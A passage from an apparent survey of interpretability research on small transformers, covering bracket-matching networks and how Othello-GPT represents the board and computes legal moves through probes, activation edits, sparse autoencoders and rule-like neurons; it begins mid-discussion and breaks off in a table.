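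The same networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned a method that works at every length. Wen and colleagues then penalized networks during training for changing their predictions when a balanced block was placed in front of the string. This brought the networks closer to the balance condition and improved their accuracy on long strings. Among networks trained without the penalty, those closer to the condition also tended to do better, but this correlation disappeared when they used unfinished strings instead of complete ones.

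### Simplified networks that fail on new strings

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes two-layer networks whose attention pattern does look like the textbook method. They were trained on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The first layer appears to compute depth, and the second attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. The two studies used different data and network designs, so it isn't clear why this pattern appeared in one and was unusual in the other.

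Researchers often study a head by keeping only the few directions in its queries and keys that vary most. Friedman and colleagues tested this practice by putting the simplified queries and keys back into the network and comparing its predictions with the original ones. They found the directions from 1,000 training strings and used three kinds of test string:

- Strings with familiar structures had the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. The original network was perfect on these.
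- Strings with new structures had sequences that did not occur in training. The original network was nearly perfect.
- Strings with greater depth had nesting beyond what the network had seen. The original network was right about 75% of the time.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures, but it differed considerably on new ones. There it often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. Whether a depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features in the queries and keys, and finer differences between depths account for less of the variation. The odd-even feature was mostly enough for familiar structures. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed at depths 11 and 12 on some strings that the original got right.

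These familiar structures are unusual inputs, though. Long bracket sequences almost never repeat because there are so many possible ones, and the longest string in the familiar set had 30 brackets, while training strings could have up to 512. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. An ordinary test on fresh strings would therefore have exposed the flaws in the four-dimensional version, but not errors that appear only at greater depth.

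Another simplification did pass that ordinary test. The researchers replaced the head's spread of attention with a weight of 1 on the highest-scoring bracket and 0 on the rest. The simplified version matched the original on familiar and new structures of all lengths, but was slightly more accurate at greater depth. In some deeper strings, the original head gives the right bracket the most weight but gives others enough to make the answer wrong. Relying on the simplified version would therefore lead someone to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

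Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head that helps repeat earlier words, the simplified network's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for deeper nesting in Java, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps predict the bracket.

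### Reading the whole network instead

Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability, because one can still work out the circuit of a particular network. On this view, the bracket studies are evidence against interpreting parts in isolation, and analyzing the whole network would avoid the problem. The balance condition supports this view because it combines the embeddings with the query and key matrices, and it holds for perfect networks whose attention patterns look nothing alike. A change in training based on the condition also worked.

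The condition describes what a perfect network must do, but it doesn't explain how an imperfect trained one reaches its answers. Redwood Research tried to explain this by following the information from the first layer to the output and testing the routes together. The errors in the separate parts of the explanation roughly added up, and the final version predicted the network's behaviour no better than a constant guess, as measured by loss.

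The reply also doesn't fully answer Friedman and colleagues. They simplified one head at a time but judged each change by the whole network's output, and the highest-scoring-bracket version passed until the nesting was deeper than in training. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could make such gaps larger. Testing whole-network explanations on harder strings would help, but only for the kinds of string that someone thinks to include. None of the three studies proves a bound on accuracy for the other kinds.

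*Failure by Interference*, from 2025, examined why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Many attention heads and neurons in these models promote their own answers independently. Some are right across a wide range of inputs, but others promote wrong brackets, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. Finding a head that matches brackets correctly would therefore not be enough to show that the model will output the right bracket. These are general-purpose models, so the result may not carry over to small bracket networks.

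## Othello-GPT: finding the board inside the network

Tracking a board game from a list of moves is harder than tracking open brackets, because a single move can change squares far from where it was made. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board in its activations. Many researchers have since studied the same network, known as Othello-GPT.

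### The game and the training

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight or diagonal line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. All the discs enclosed in this way flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

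Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its vectors have 512 entries. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the network that adds modulo 113. Its tokens are the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random and trained the network to predict each move from the ones before it. The data don't show that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours, and they contain no strategy. Because all legal moves are equally likely, the best prediction divides the probability evenly among them, so the network has to learn which moves are legal.

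On new games, the network's most probable move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the second network's error rate was only 0.02%, compared with 0.01% for the first.

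### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons had error rates between 1.7% and 4.6% from the fourth layer on, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way".

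In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda writes that he expected networks to store features as directions, which a linear probe can read. He therefore suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing the board from simpler features. Looking through individual neurons, he found some that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. The main results took him about 20 hours.

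The opening of a game shows why the labels matter. Suppose black plays C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White answers with C4, which turns the black disc on D4 white. The discs on D5 and E4 stay as they are during white's move. Now suppose, as a simplification, that the network stores +1 for a disc of the player to move ("mine") and −1 for a disc of the opponent ("yours"):

| Moment | D5, a black disc | E4, a white disc |
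|---|---|---|
| After C5, white to move | yours, −1 | mine, +1 |
| After C4, black to move | mine, +1 | yours, −1 |

Both numbers change sign although neither disc has changed. Over a whole game, black discs have the value +1 about as often as −1, and so do white discs, so a linear probe can't use this number to tell the colours apart. It can still recognize empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identifies all of these and guesses the colour of the rest would get roughly a quarter of the board wrong, close to the linear probes' error rate. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining the number with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects the original nonlinear probes did this.

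Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the new labels systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The table gives each probe's accuracy in its best layer.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common colour for that square and move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
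| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

An accuracy of 99.6% means an average of about one wrong square in every four boards. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu obtained nearly the same figures in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) and found that the new labels also work for an Othello network with a single layer.

This is strong decoding evidence, since a linear probe has little capacity to compute the board itself. It also shows how much a negative result depends on the choice of labels, because someone who tried only linear probes for black and white would have missed a board that was there in a simple form. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected a nonlinear one.

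### Editing the board

A probe may be able to decode the board from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use the board to predict moves. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

After black opens with C5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. A researcher can then edit the network's activations so that D5 reads as white instead of black. On the edited board, white's legal moves are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal because it would need a black disc on D5 to enclose, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal because the white disc on D5 can help enclose black ones. No legal game leads to this board, since black's first move always turns a disc over. If the network's five most probable moves after the edit are the five legal ones, its predictions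 can't come from memorized games that were similar.

The researchers scored 1,000 edits of this kind and 1,000 that led to boards that can occur in play. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal ones left out. The average was 0.06 errors for the impossible boards and 0.12 for the possible ones, compared with about 2.6 when they left the activations unchanged. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the lists had no errors.

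Li and colleagues made these edits with gradient descent, changing the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe gave the desired answer. Nanda and colleagues replaced this with a single addition:

x′ = x + α · p

Here x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They also tried removing discs.

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
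|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports nearly perfect edits using probe directions. The network clearly uses something very close to what the probes read.

Li and colleagues found that when they changed a disc in only one layer, the next layer tended to restore it, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth on. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. One possible reason is that later layers still use information from before the edit. In his post, Nanda called the interventions the weakest part of his work, because he had tried only single cases and had to adjust the settings. The later benchmark addresses the first concern by testing 1,000 cases, but its score depends only on which moves rank highest, so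 it doesn't show whether the probabilities match those the network would give on a real board.

The board doesn't account for everything the network does, either. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly, and the earliest at which the network's most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. If the network computes the legal moves from the board, the board should appear first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and did so more often as the game went on. The result was similar when the researchers required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The probes also became less accurate late in the game.

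Edits still worked after move 30, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network continues to use the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. They could not tell whether the network doesn't need a complete board at that stage or fails to compute one.

### Finding the board without labels

The probes needed a label for every square, and linear probes worked well only with the right labels. Researchers rarely know the right labels for a network whose inner workings they don't understand. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, and researchers can test one on Othello-GPT by checking whether the autoencoder's features match what they already know the network represents about the board.

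The first results with sparse autoencoders, in a 2024 research report cited by Cao and colleagues, recovered only 9 of 180 board features (180 is probably the three possible states of each of the 60 playable squares). The report used a different Othello network from the one Li and colleagues had trained, which may partly explain the low number.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) made a more thorough attempt in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They trained over 500 autoencoders on the original network, using activations after the sixth layer, and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. To measure coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each possible fact about a disc, such as "D5 holds a black disc", and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they took every feature that is right at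 least 95% of the time about some fact, and compared the board these features jointly indicate with the real one.

| Best result on Othello | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders evidently preserve most of the information about the board, but seldom as one feature per square. A feature might fire only when D5 and two of its neighbours all hold black discs. D5 would hold a black disc whenever the feature fired, but if the feature fired in only 35% of the positions with a black disc on D5, its F1 score would be 0.52. Several such features can together fire in most of those positions, which would explain a high reconstruction score with low coverage.

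The autoencoders' reconstruction score of 0.95 depended on the researchers' prior knowledge of the board. Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 games with known boards to decide which features stood for which squares. They also used only activations from just before white's moves, so that "mine" and "yours" always referred to the same colours. Someone without this knowledge would have thousands of features and no list to compare them with. The researchers note that the scores depend on which facts they thought to include.

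Other studies are more favourable to autoencoders. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues trained a dictionary on the output of each part of the network. They found features for own and opposing discs in the middle layers, and features for empty squares and legal moves in later layers. They report finding every type of feature known from earlier work, which is a weaker claim than finding one for every square. In *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), Du, Hong and Imran compared autoencoders with linear probes on this network and preferred the autoencoders. Results also depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds with about the same number of active features, and their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

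### Networks trained on expert games

All these results concern a network trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on about 112,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. Its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of the squares. They then changed each square in turn to see which ones affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about strategy.

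In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether such networks treat two move lists that lead to the same board in the same way. According to Cao and colleagues, the network trained on championship games did not. It could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can produce legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board that can be read almost perfectly from inside it, while probably relying on memorized patterns. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the championship network was noticeably less than perfect on both measures, so ordinary tests would already have given some warning.

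Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on both sets of games, with and without earlier training on text. The table shows how often the models' most probable moves were illegal after training on each full set.

| Training and test games | One move | Two moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Championship, about 130,000 games | 3.3–13.7% | 21.9–37.2% |
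| Random, about 24 million games | under 0.1% | 2.8–6.2% |

The two sets of games differ in size as well as in kind. With 20,000 training games of each kind, the models did better on championship games, with error rates of 4.8–19.7% compared with 23.7–41.5% on random games. Expert games probably resemble one another more, so a model can get further by repeating familiar patterns. That would fit the findings of Vafa and colleagues, and it means a low error rate on expert games is weaker evidence that a model tracks the board than the same rate on random games.

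Yuan and Søgaard present their work as "considerably stronger evidence" that language models learn the board. Most of this evidence comes from comparing models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, without specifying which activations corresponded, and then measured how similar the mapped activations were. The similarity ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. The abstract includes a figure of up to 99% accuracy in identifying the board without labels, but none of the tables contains this result.

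Similarity between models doesn't establish that they share a correct board. Two models could match because both record how far the game has progressed or what the last move was. The compared models were trained on only 20,000 games each, and the top prediction of those trained on random games was still illegal at least a quarter of the time. Yuan and Søgaard did not compare the activations with labelled boards, so probes and edits remain stronger evidence.

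The jump in errors from one move to two is also hard to interpret. Predicting a move after a legal one is the same task as before, so a model that tracks the board should not make more errors on the second move. Cao and colleagues had the original network continue 1,000 games for 58 moves each, sampling each move from its output probabilities. All the moves were legal in 885 of these games. If about 5% of second moves went wrong, very few games would have had only legal moves, so the figures for two moves may partly reflect how Yuan and Søgaard set up the test.

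### Detecting illegal moves from the activations

The same 1,000 games show that Othello-GPT makes illegal moves more often than its error rate of 0.01% suggests. That rate covers only the most probable move at each step. When moves are sampled from the network's probabilities, about one in 500 is illegal, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. Cao and colleagues also calculated the risk directly from the probabilities and report that it reaches 7.1% at move 58. In the main text they call this the probability of an illegal next move, but according to the appendix the curve adds up the risk over all moves so far.

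They then tried to detect illegal moves from the activations after the sixth layer, using legal games in which they had replaced one move with an illegal one. A linear probe trained on labelled examples was right about 89% of the time when half the moves were illegal. But the labels came from a program that implements the rules, and it can find every illegal move without using the network's activations.

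Their second detector uses no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

where z_t is the vector at move t. The researchers compared each distance with the average for that move number in 2,000 legal games. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual. The detector therefore compares the four steps beginning with the suspected move with the four before it, and can give a verdict only after three more moves.

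Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector scores the illegal move higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does better on moves to empty squares that enclose no opposing disc (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%). Measuring the steps between an autoencoder's features instead raised the overall figure to 75% for the best of the eight kinds.

In these tests, the later moves came from the original game and no longer fitted the changed board, so some of the signal may come from those moves rather than the violation itself. The researchers also did not test the detector on illegal moves the network itself had made. The version without an autoencoder, at the threshold they chose, caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. If it worked equally well on the network's own games, where about one move in 500 is illegal, only about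 one alarm in 230 would be correct.

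## Othello-GPT: how it computes the board and the legal moves

Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but they have only partly explained how the network computes the board from a list of moves and how it computes the set of legal moves from the board. They disagree about whether a compact explanation exists.

### Eight layers for up to sixty moves

A person following a game from a list of moves keeps one board and updates it after each move. Each update has to start from the board left by the previous move, because the discs a move flips depend on who owns the discs around it.

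Othello-GPT can't compute each board by updating the finished board from the previous move. When it processes move 20, an attention head in the fifth layer can read the vectors at earlier positions, but only as they stood after the fourth layer. If the network finishes the board at every position in the fifth layer, the finished board for move 19 is available at move 20 only from the sixth layer on, when the board for move 20 is already finished. Passing a finished board from each move to the next would take one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It therefore has to build the boards for all positions at once, from information about earlier positions that is still incomplete.

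Early work offered some clues about how Othello-GPT computes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score that rises from 0.75 after the first layer to 0.97 after the sixth. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that such heads attend to moves across the whole game in the early layers and mostly to nearby moves in the later ones.

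### Which squares are empty

In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied both questions in the network trained on random games. They started with the easiest part of the board to compute, which is which squares are empty. Apart from the four central squares, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the list of moves, regardless of any flips.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from the project, traces this computation to the first layer. That layer has 2,048 neurons, and each of the 60 playable squares appears to have its own, which fires when a player has just taken that square. The neuron pushes the residual stream away from the direction that represents "empty". Its input comes almost entirely from the embedding of the current move.

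Attention heads have to supply the earlier moves. One head in the first layer copies the previous move, and another copies the one before that. Other heads in this layer attend to all earlier moves by one player or the other, which would be enough to cover the rest of the game, but the note only conjectures this. The researchers didn't check whether the network has other ways of finding empty squares.

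Oddly, this simple circuit uses a special neuron to mark the current move's square as filled, even though the embedding already identifies the move and the network could mark the square without that neuron. The note suggests that the network may store the fact twice because it has spare capacity.

### A rule that guesses who owns a disc

Ownership is harder to compute because it depends on flips. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, starts with a case in which the network is undecided about C4 after the first layer and gets it right after the second. Part of the change comes from one neuron in the second layer, which follows this rule:

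If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" here means the player who has just moved. The neuron fires in response to A4, but a neuron in the first layer blocks it if B4 is empty. Three attention heads carry the information about B4. The mechanism for C4 is assumed to be similar, but the note doesn't trace it.

The rule does not check whether the disc on A4 encloses anything on this line, but it is still a good guess. Suppose Black has just played A4. D4 and E4 are central squares and always hold discs, so if B4 and C4 do too, the line from A4 to E4 has no gaps. If B4 is white, a black disc on C4, D4 or E4 encloses it, and it turns black. B4 can stay white only if C4, D4 and E4 are all white.

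If B4 to E4 are all white and F4 is empty, Black's move flips nothing on this line and must capture discs in another direction. It is now White's turn, so B4 and C4 should read as "mine", but the neuron fires anyway and pushes them towards "yours". The neuron misfired in seven of the 50 test games. Both squares should have been "mine" in two of these games, and only C4 in the other five. The probe gave the right answer by the fifth layer in all seven. In one of the games where both squares should have been "mine", it read them as "yours" after the third layer, as undecided after the fourth, and correctly as "mine" after the fifth. The note does not identify what corrects the error.

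Cao and colleagues describe this neuron as firing after a move that encloses discs, but the seven misfires show that it fires under a looser condition. In six other games, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron did not fire, as the rule predicts. These games are weaker support for the rule than they seem, because the note's condition about empty squares was added after the same 50 games had been examined.

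The rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change in the network's answer about C4 in the original case. The neuron contributed about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation came from the signal that someone had played A4. The note conjectures that the network computes ownership by adding up very many rules of this kind, but leaves testing this to later work.

### Copying colours, then flipping discs

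Maar (2025) proposed that the attention heads might copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, and that the MLP layers might place the new disc and flip the discs it encloses.

Because the labels "mine" and "yours" swap after every move, the copying must account for whose turn it was. A head that attends only to every second move can do this by always swapping the labels or always keeping them. The heads also give less weight to distant moves, and what they copy is strongest where a disc has just flipped. The result is roughly the colour the disc took when it last flipped.

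This arrangement fits the limits on a transformer because the heads need only the rough boards that the previous layer produced for earlier moves. Averaging over several moves can also correct a mistake in one of those boards. In Maar's example, after the first layer, the network's board wrongly showed D3 as "yours". D3 had flipped three moves earlier, and the second layer's heads copied enough of that signal to change the reading to "mine".

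To test the account, Maar reduced the heads' input to a few directions, such as those for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". Across 64,000 games, the reduced and the real attention outputs gave the same colour for 81.8% of discs, compared with about half for guessing. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Using the "flipped" direction alone gave 76.8% agreement overall. Maar considers the copying account a rough approximation of something more complicated.

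The second part of the proposal failed its test. Maar had seen neurons that seemed to detect exact flips. For example, one neuron in the second layer appeared to fire when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 enclosed a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. Maar listed every rule of this form, specifying the closing disc, the direction and the number of discs to flip, and assigned neurons to each rule according to how much more active they were when it applied. At each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all others in the layer with their averages. If the proposal were right, the layer would still have flipped the correct discs, but it did no better than when Maar replaced every neuron's activation. Later layers did do better, but only a few of their neurons were replaced because so many matched some rule.

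Maar counts this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but warns that the test covered only one specific set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. The result also seems to be weaker evidence against loose rules like the one for A4, which was not meant to identify flips exactly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later cited Maar for identifying global "flip" circuits. However, only the copying account had received some support, and the mechanism that flips discs remained unexplained.

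### Neurons that recognize legal moves

It is clearer how the network computes the legal moves. A move is legal if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs. A move in a corner can enclose one to six discs along each of three lines, so 18 patterns can make it legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns over the whole board.

They then looked for neurons that are active when one of these patterns is on the board. Many neurons respond to several patterns, so the researchers tested each neuron as a detector for any pattern in its group, and kept those whose patterns all make the same move legal. In the second half of the network, 610 of these neurons had an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. Those in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and removing the single-move restriction raised the coverage to 90.6%.

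Removing these neurons one at a time had small effects. In the fourth to seventh layers, removing a neuron while one of its patterns was on the board lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average. If ten moves are legal, each should have a probability of 10%, so even a drop of 1.5 percentage points would leave the move at 8.5%, still consistent with a legal move. The probability of other squares rose by only 0.03% on average, so the neurons do mainly affect the matching move. But each neuron evidently has little effect alone, perhaps because several contribute to the same move.

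In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons activate when a move is legal and lower its probability. Lin and colleagues suspect that this evens out the probabilities, because a move that several earlier neurons promote would otherwise score too high.

Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far. The move number can help predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal near the end. But the rules of Othello do not use the move number, so a network that relies on it is using a statistical shortcut.

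The network mostly settles the board around the sixth layer, but it computes some information about the legal moves much earlier, so the two steps overlap. Maar found that the last MLP layer hardly depends on the detailed board representation at its own position. When Maar gave it only the vector from after the first layer and the output of the last attention layer, the share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061% in 1,024 games. The last attention layer still read the full vectors, so board information could reach the MLP layer through it.

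Lin and colleagues concluded from this that the network has probably learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each apply to a small part of the board and are not always correct. They presented this as their best guess in an interim report, and said they could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

### Decision trees for individual neurons

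Singh and colleagues automated the search for rule-like neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A neuron might be active when C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine", which makes C1 a legal move along that diagonal.

The sixth layer was among the easiest to describe. For 913 of its 2,048 neurons (45%), a decision tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. The trees fitted the other neurons less well, partly because each prediction could use at most four questions. A pattern with four enclosed discs involves six squares, which is too many to check with four questions.

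Replacing the rule-like neurons with their trees kept the network's predictions highly accurate, while removing the neurons sharply reduced accuracy, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute, although all the other neurons and the attention heads were left unchanged.

A second experiment tested whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal in different directions. They zeroed every neuron whose tree matched the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with control positions containing only the second. The results were weaker for the 12 squares next to the centre, so they also calculated averages without those squares.

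| Effect on the move | All squares, matched pattern | All squares, control | Without 12 central squares, matched pattern | Without 12 central squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

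The last row, which excludes the central squares, shows the roughly tenfold difference that Singh and colleagues emphasize. With all squares included, the difference is about fourfold, and the average drop in probability is only about twice as large as in the control. The neurons affect a move more when it is legal because of a pattern that their trees describe, but they also affect the same move when a different pattern makes it legal.

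The effects on the matched patterns are also incomplete. When the researchers removed every neuron they had found for a pattern, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their original probability, even excluding the central squares. An illegal move should have a probability close to zero, so the network usually still identified the move as legal. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. These could be neurons with longer rules, groups of neurons that are meaningful only together, or attention heads.

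### Sparse features on a smaller board

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, looked for better units than single neurons in a six-layer network trained on a 6 × 6 board. Of the network's top predictions, 99.62% are legal. Zhang trained a transcoder with a dictionary of 8,192 features to replace each MLP layer. The network's accuracy stayed above 99% with each replacement, so the features preserve nearly everything needed to find legal moves.

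Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature is active. Each tree could use up to ten tests, drawn from roughly 700 facts about the board and recent moves. The table shows how many features the trees predicted at two levels of accuracy.

| Layer | Features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| Second | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| Third | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
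| Fourth | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| Fifth | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| Last | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Features in the first layer often follow very simple rules, such as "nobody has played on square 27". Features in later layers combine more conditions, and in the last layer almost none has a nearly perfect description.

The abstract nevertheless reports that a single tree fully explains more than 70% of features. This figure comes from a separate comparison of single trees with random forests of 100 trees. Zhang counted a feature as simple if both methods reached an F1 score above 0.9, a much lower threshold than 0.99. The last layer has just over half of all features, so its rate of 70.8% largely determines the overall figure. Across all layers, only about 7% of features pass the stricter test.

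"Fully explains" is therefore misleading. Zhang writes that most of the trees for the last layer are deep, complex and not really understandable to a person. The scores may also be too generous. Zhang trained the trees on samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, and if the scores come from similar samples, they understate how often the trees give false positives in ordinary play. A typical feature in the last layer is active about 7% of the time. At that rate, if a tree had a precision and recall of 0.9 on a balanced sample, only about four in ten of its positive predictions would be correct in ordinary play, and its F1 score would fall to about 0.56.

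The comparison does support Zhang's more limited point that combining many trees adds little. For 13% of the transcoder features, neither method reached 0.9. Zhang attributes this to the list of 700 facts, which may lack the concepts these features represent.

Zhang also changed individual features to see whether the network uses them. In the first layer, one feature represents "the latest move is 32" and another represents "the latest move is 18". When Zhang swapped them, the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Changing features that represent the board had a less complete effect. Zhang switched off nine features in the fifth layer that represent an opposing disc on one square. The probability of a move that is legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but the probability of the moves that need the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so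 the network still acted largely as if the disc were there. All six of Zhang's experiments used the same game.

These features do not explain the whole computation. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposed tracing features back through the heads and MLP layers, a method that could in theory follow most of the information flow in an Othello network. Zhang considers complete tracing impossible for now in the 6 × 6 network, because so few of its late features have a clear meaning.

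### Whether there is a shorter algorithm to find

A network of this design may have had no shorter method available, so calling what it learned a "bag of heuristics" may wrongly suggest that it failed to learn something neater.

For legal moves, the objection is persuasive. A programmer would write the rule as a loop over squares, directions and distances. A transformer cannot loop within a layer, so it has to make these checks in parallel, each with its own neurons. The full rule requires 1,036 separate checks, and a researcher who examines one neuron sees only a local pattern. One would therefore expect hundreds of pattern neurons whether the network implements the full rule or only a collection of local patterns.

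Regularity would be better evidence. If the neurons together carry out the short rule, every pattern should have an equally reliable detector, and nothing outside the rules should affect the answer. But a quarter of the patterns had no detector that met the strict threshold, and some neurons respond to the move number, which is not part of the rules. This suggests that the network uses approximate rules, although groups of neurons could detect the missing patterns together, and a search for single neurons would not find them.

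The network can't compute the board from a finished version of the previous position. Estimating the board from local evidence and correcting the estimate in later layers may be close to the best that eight layers can do. The A4 rule gives a sensible estimate of this kind, but none of these studies proves that a better method is impossible. Lin and colleagues point out that the network is large for its task and can store many rules, and they suggest training smaller networks to see whether those learn something more systematic.

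The stored board does have some shared structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that uses one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state ("mine", "yours" or empty). It turns the network's activations into a matrix B and scores state c on square s as

r_s · B · f_c

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was 99% accurate and needed 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. The real reduction is smaller, because only the differences between a linear probe's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, would be enough. Still, the vectors for the squares reflect the layout of the board, which the network was never given. These results concern how the network stores the board, and separate local rules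 could still produce that representation.

If no shorter algorithm exists, a complete explanation would have to list a very large number of rules and their strengths, and show that wrong guesses do not outweigh right ones in any position.

### What the existing accounts cover

The table follows the computation from a move to the network's prediction for the 8 × 8 board.

| Step | What researchers can explain | What is missing |
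|---|---|---|
| Registering the latest move | One neuron per square in the first layer | Why the network needs these neurons |
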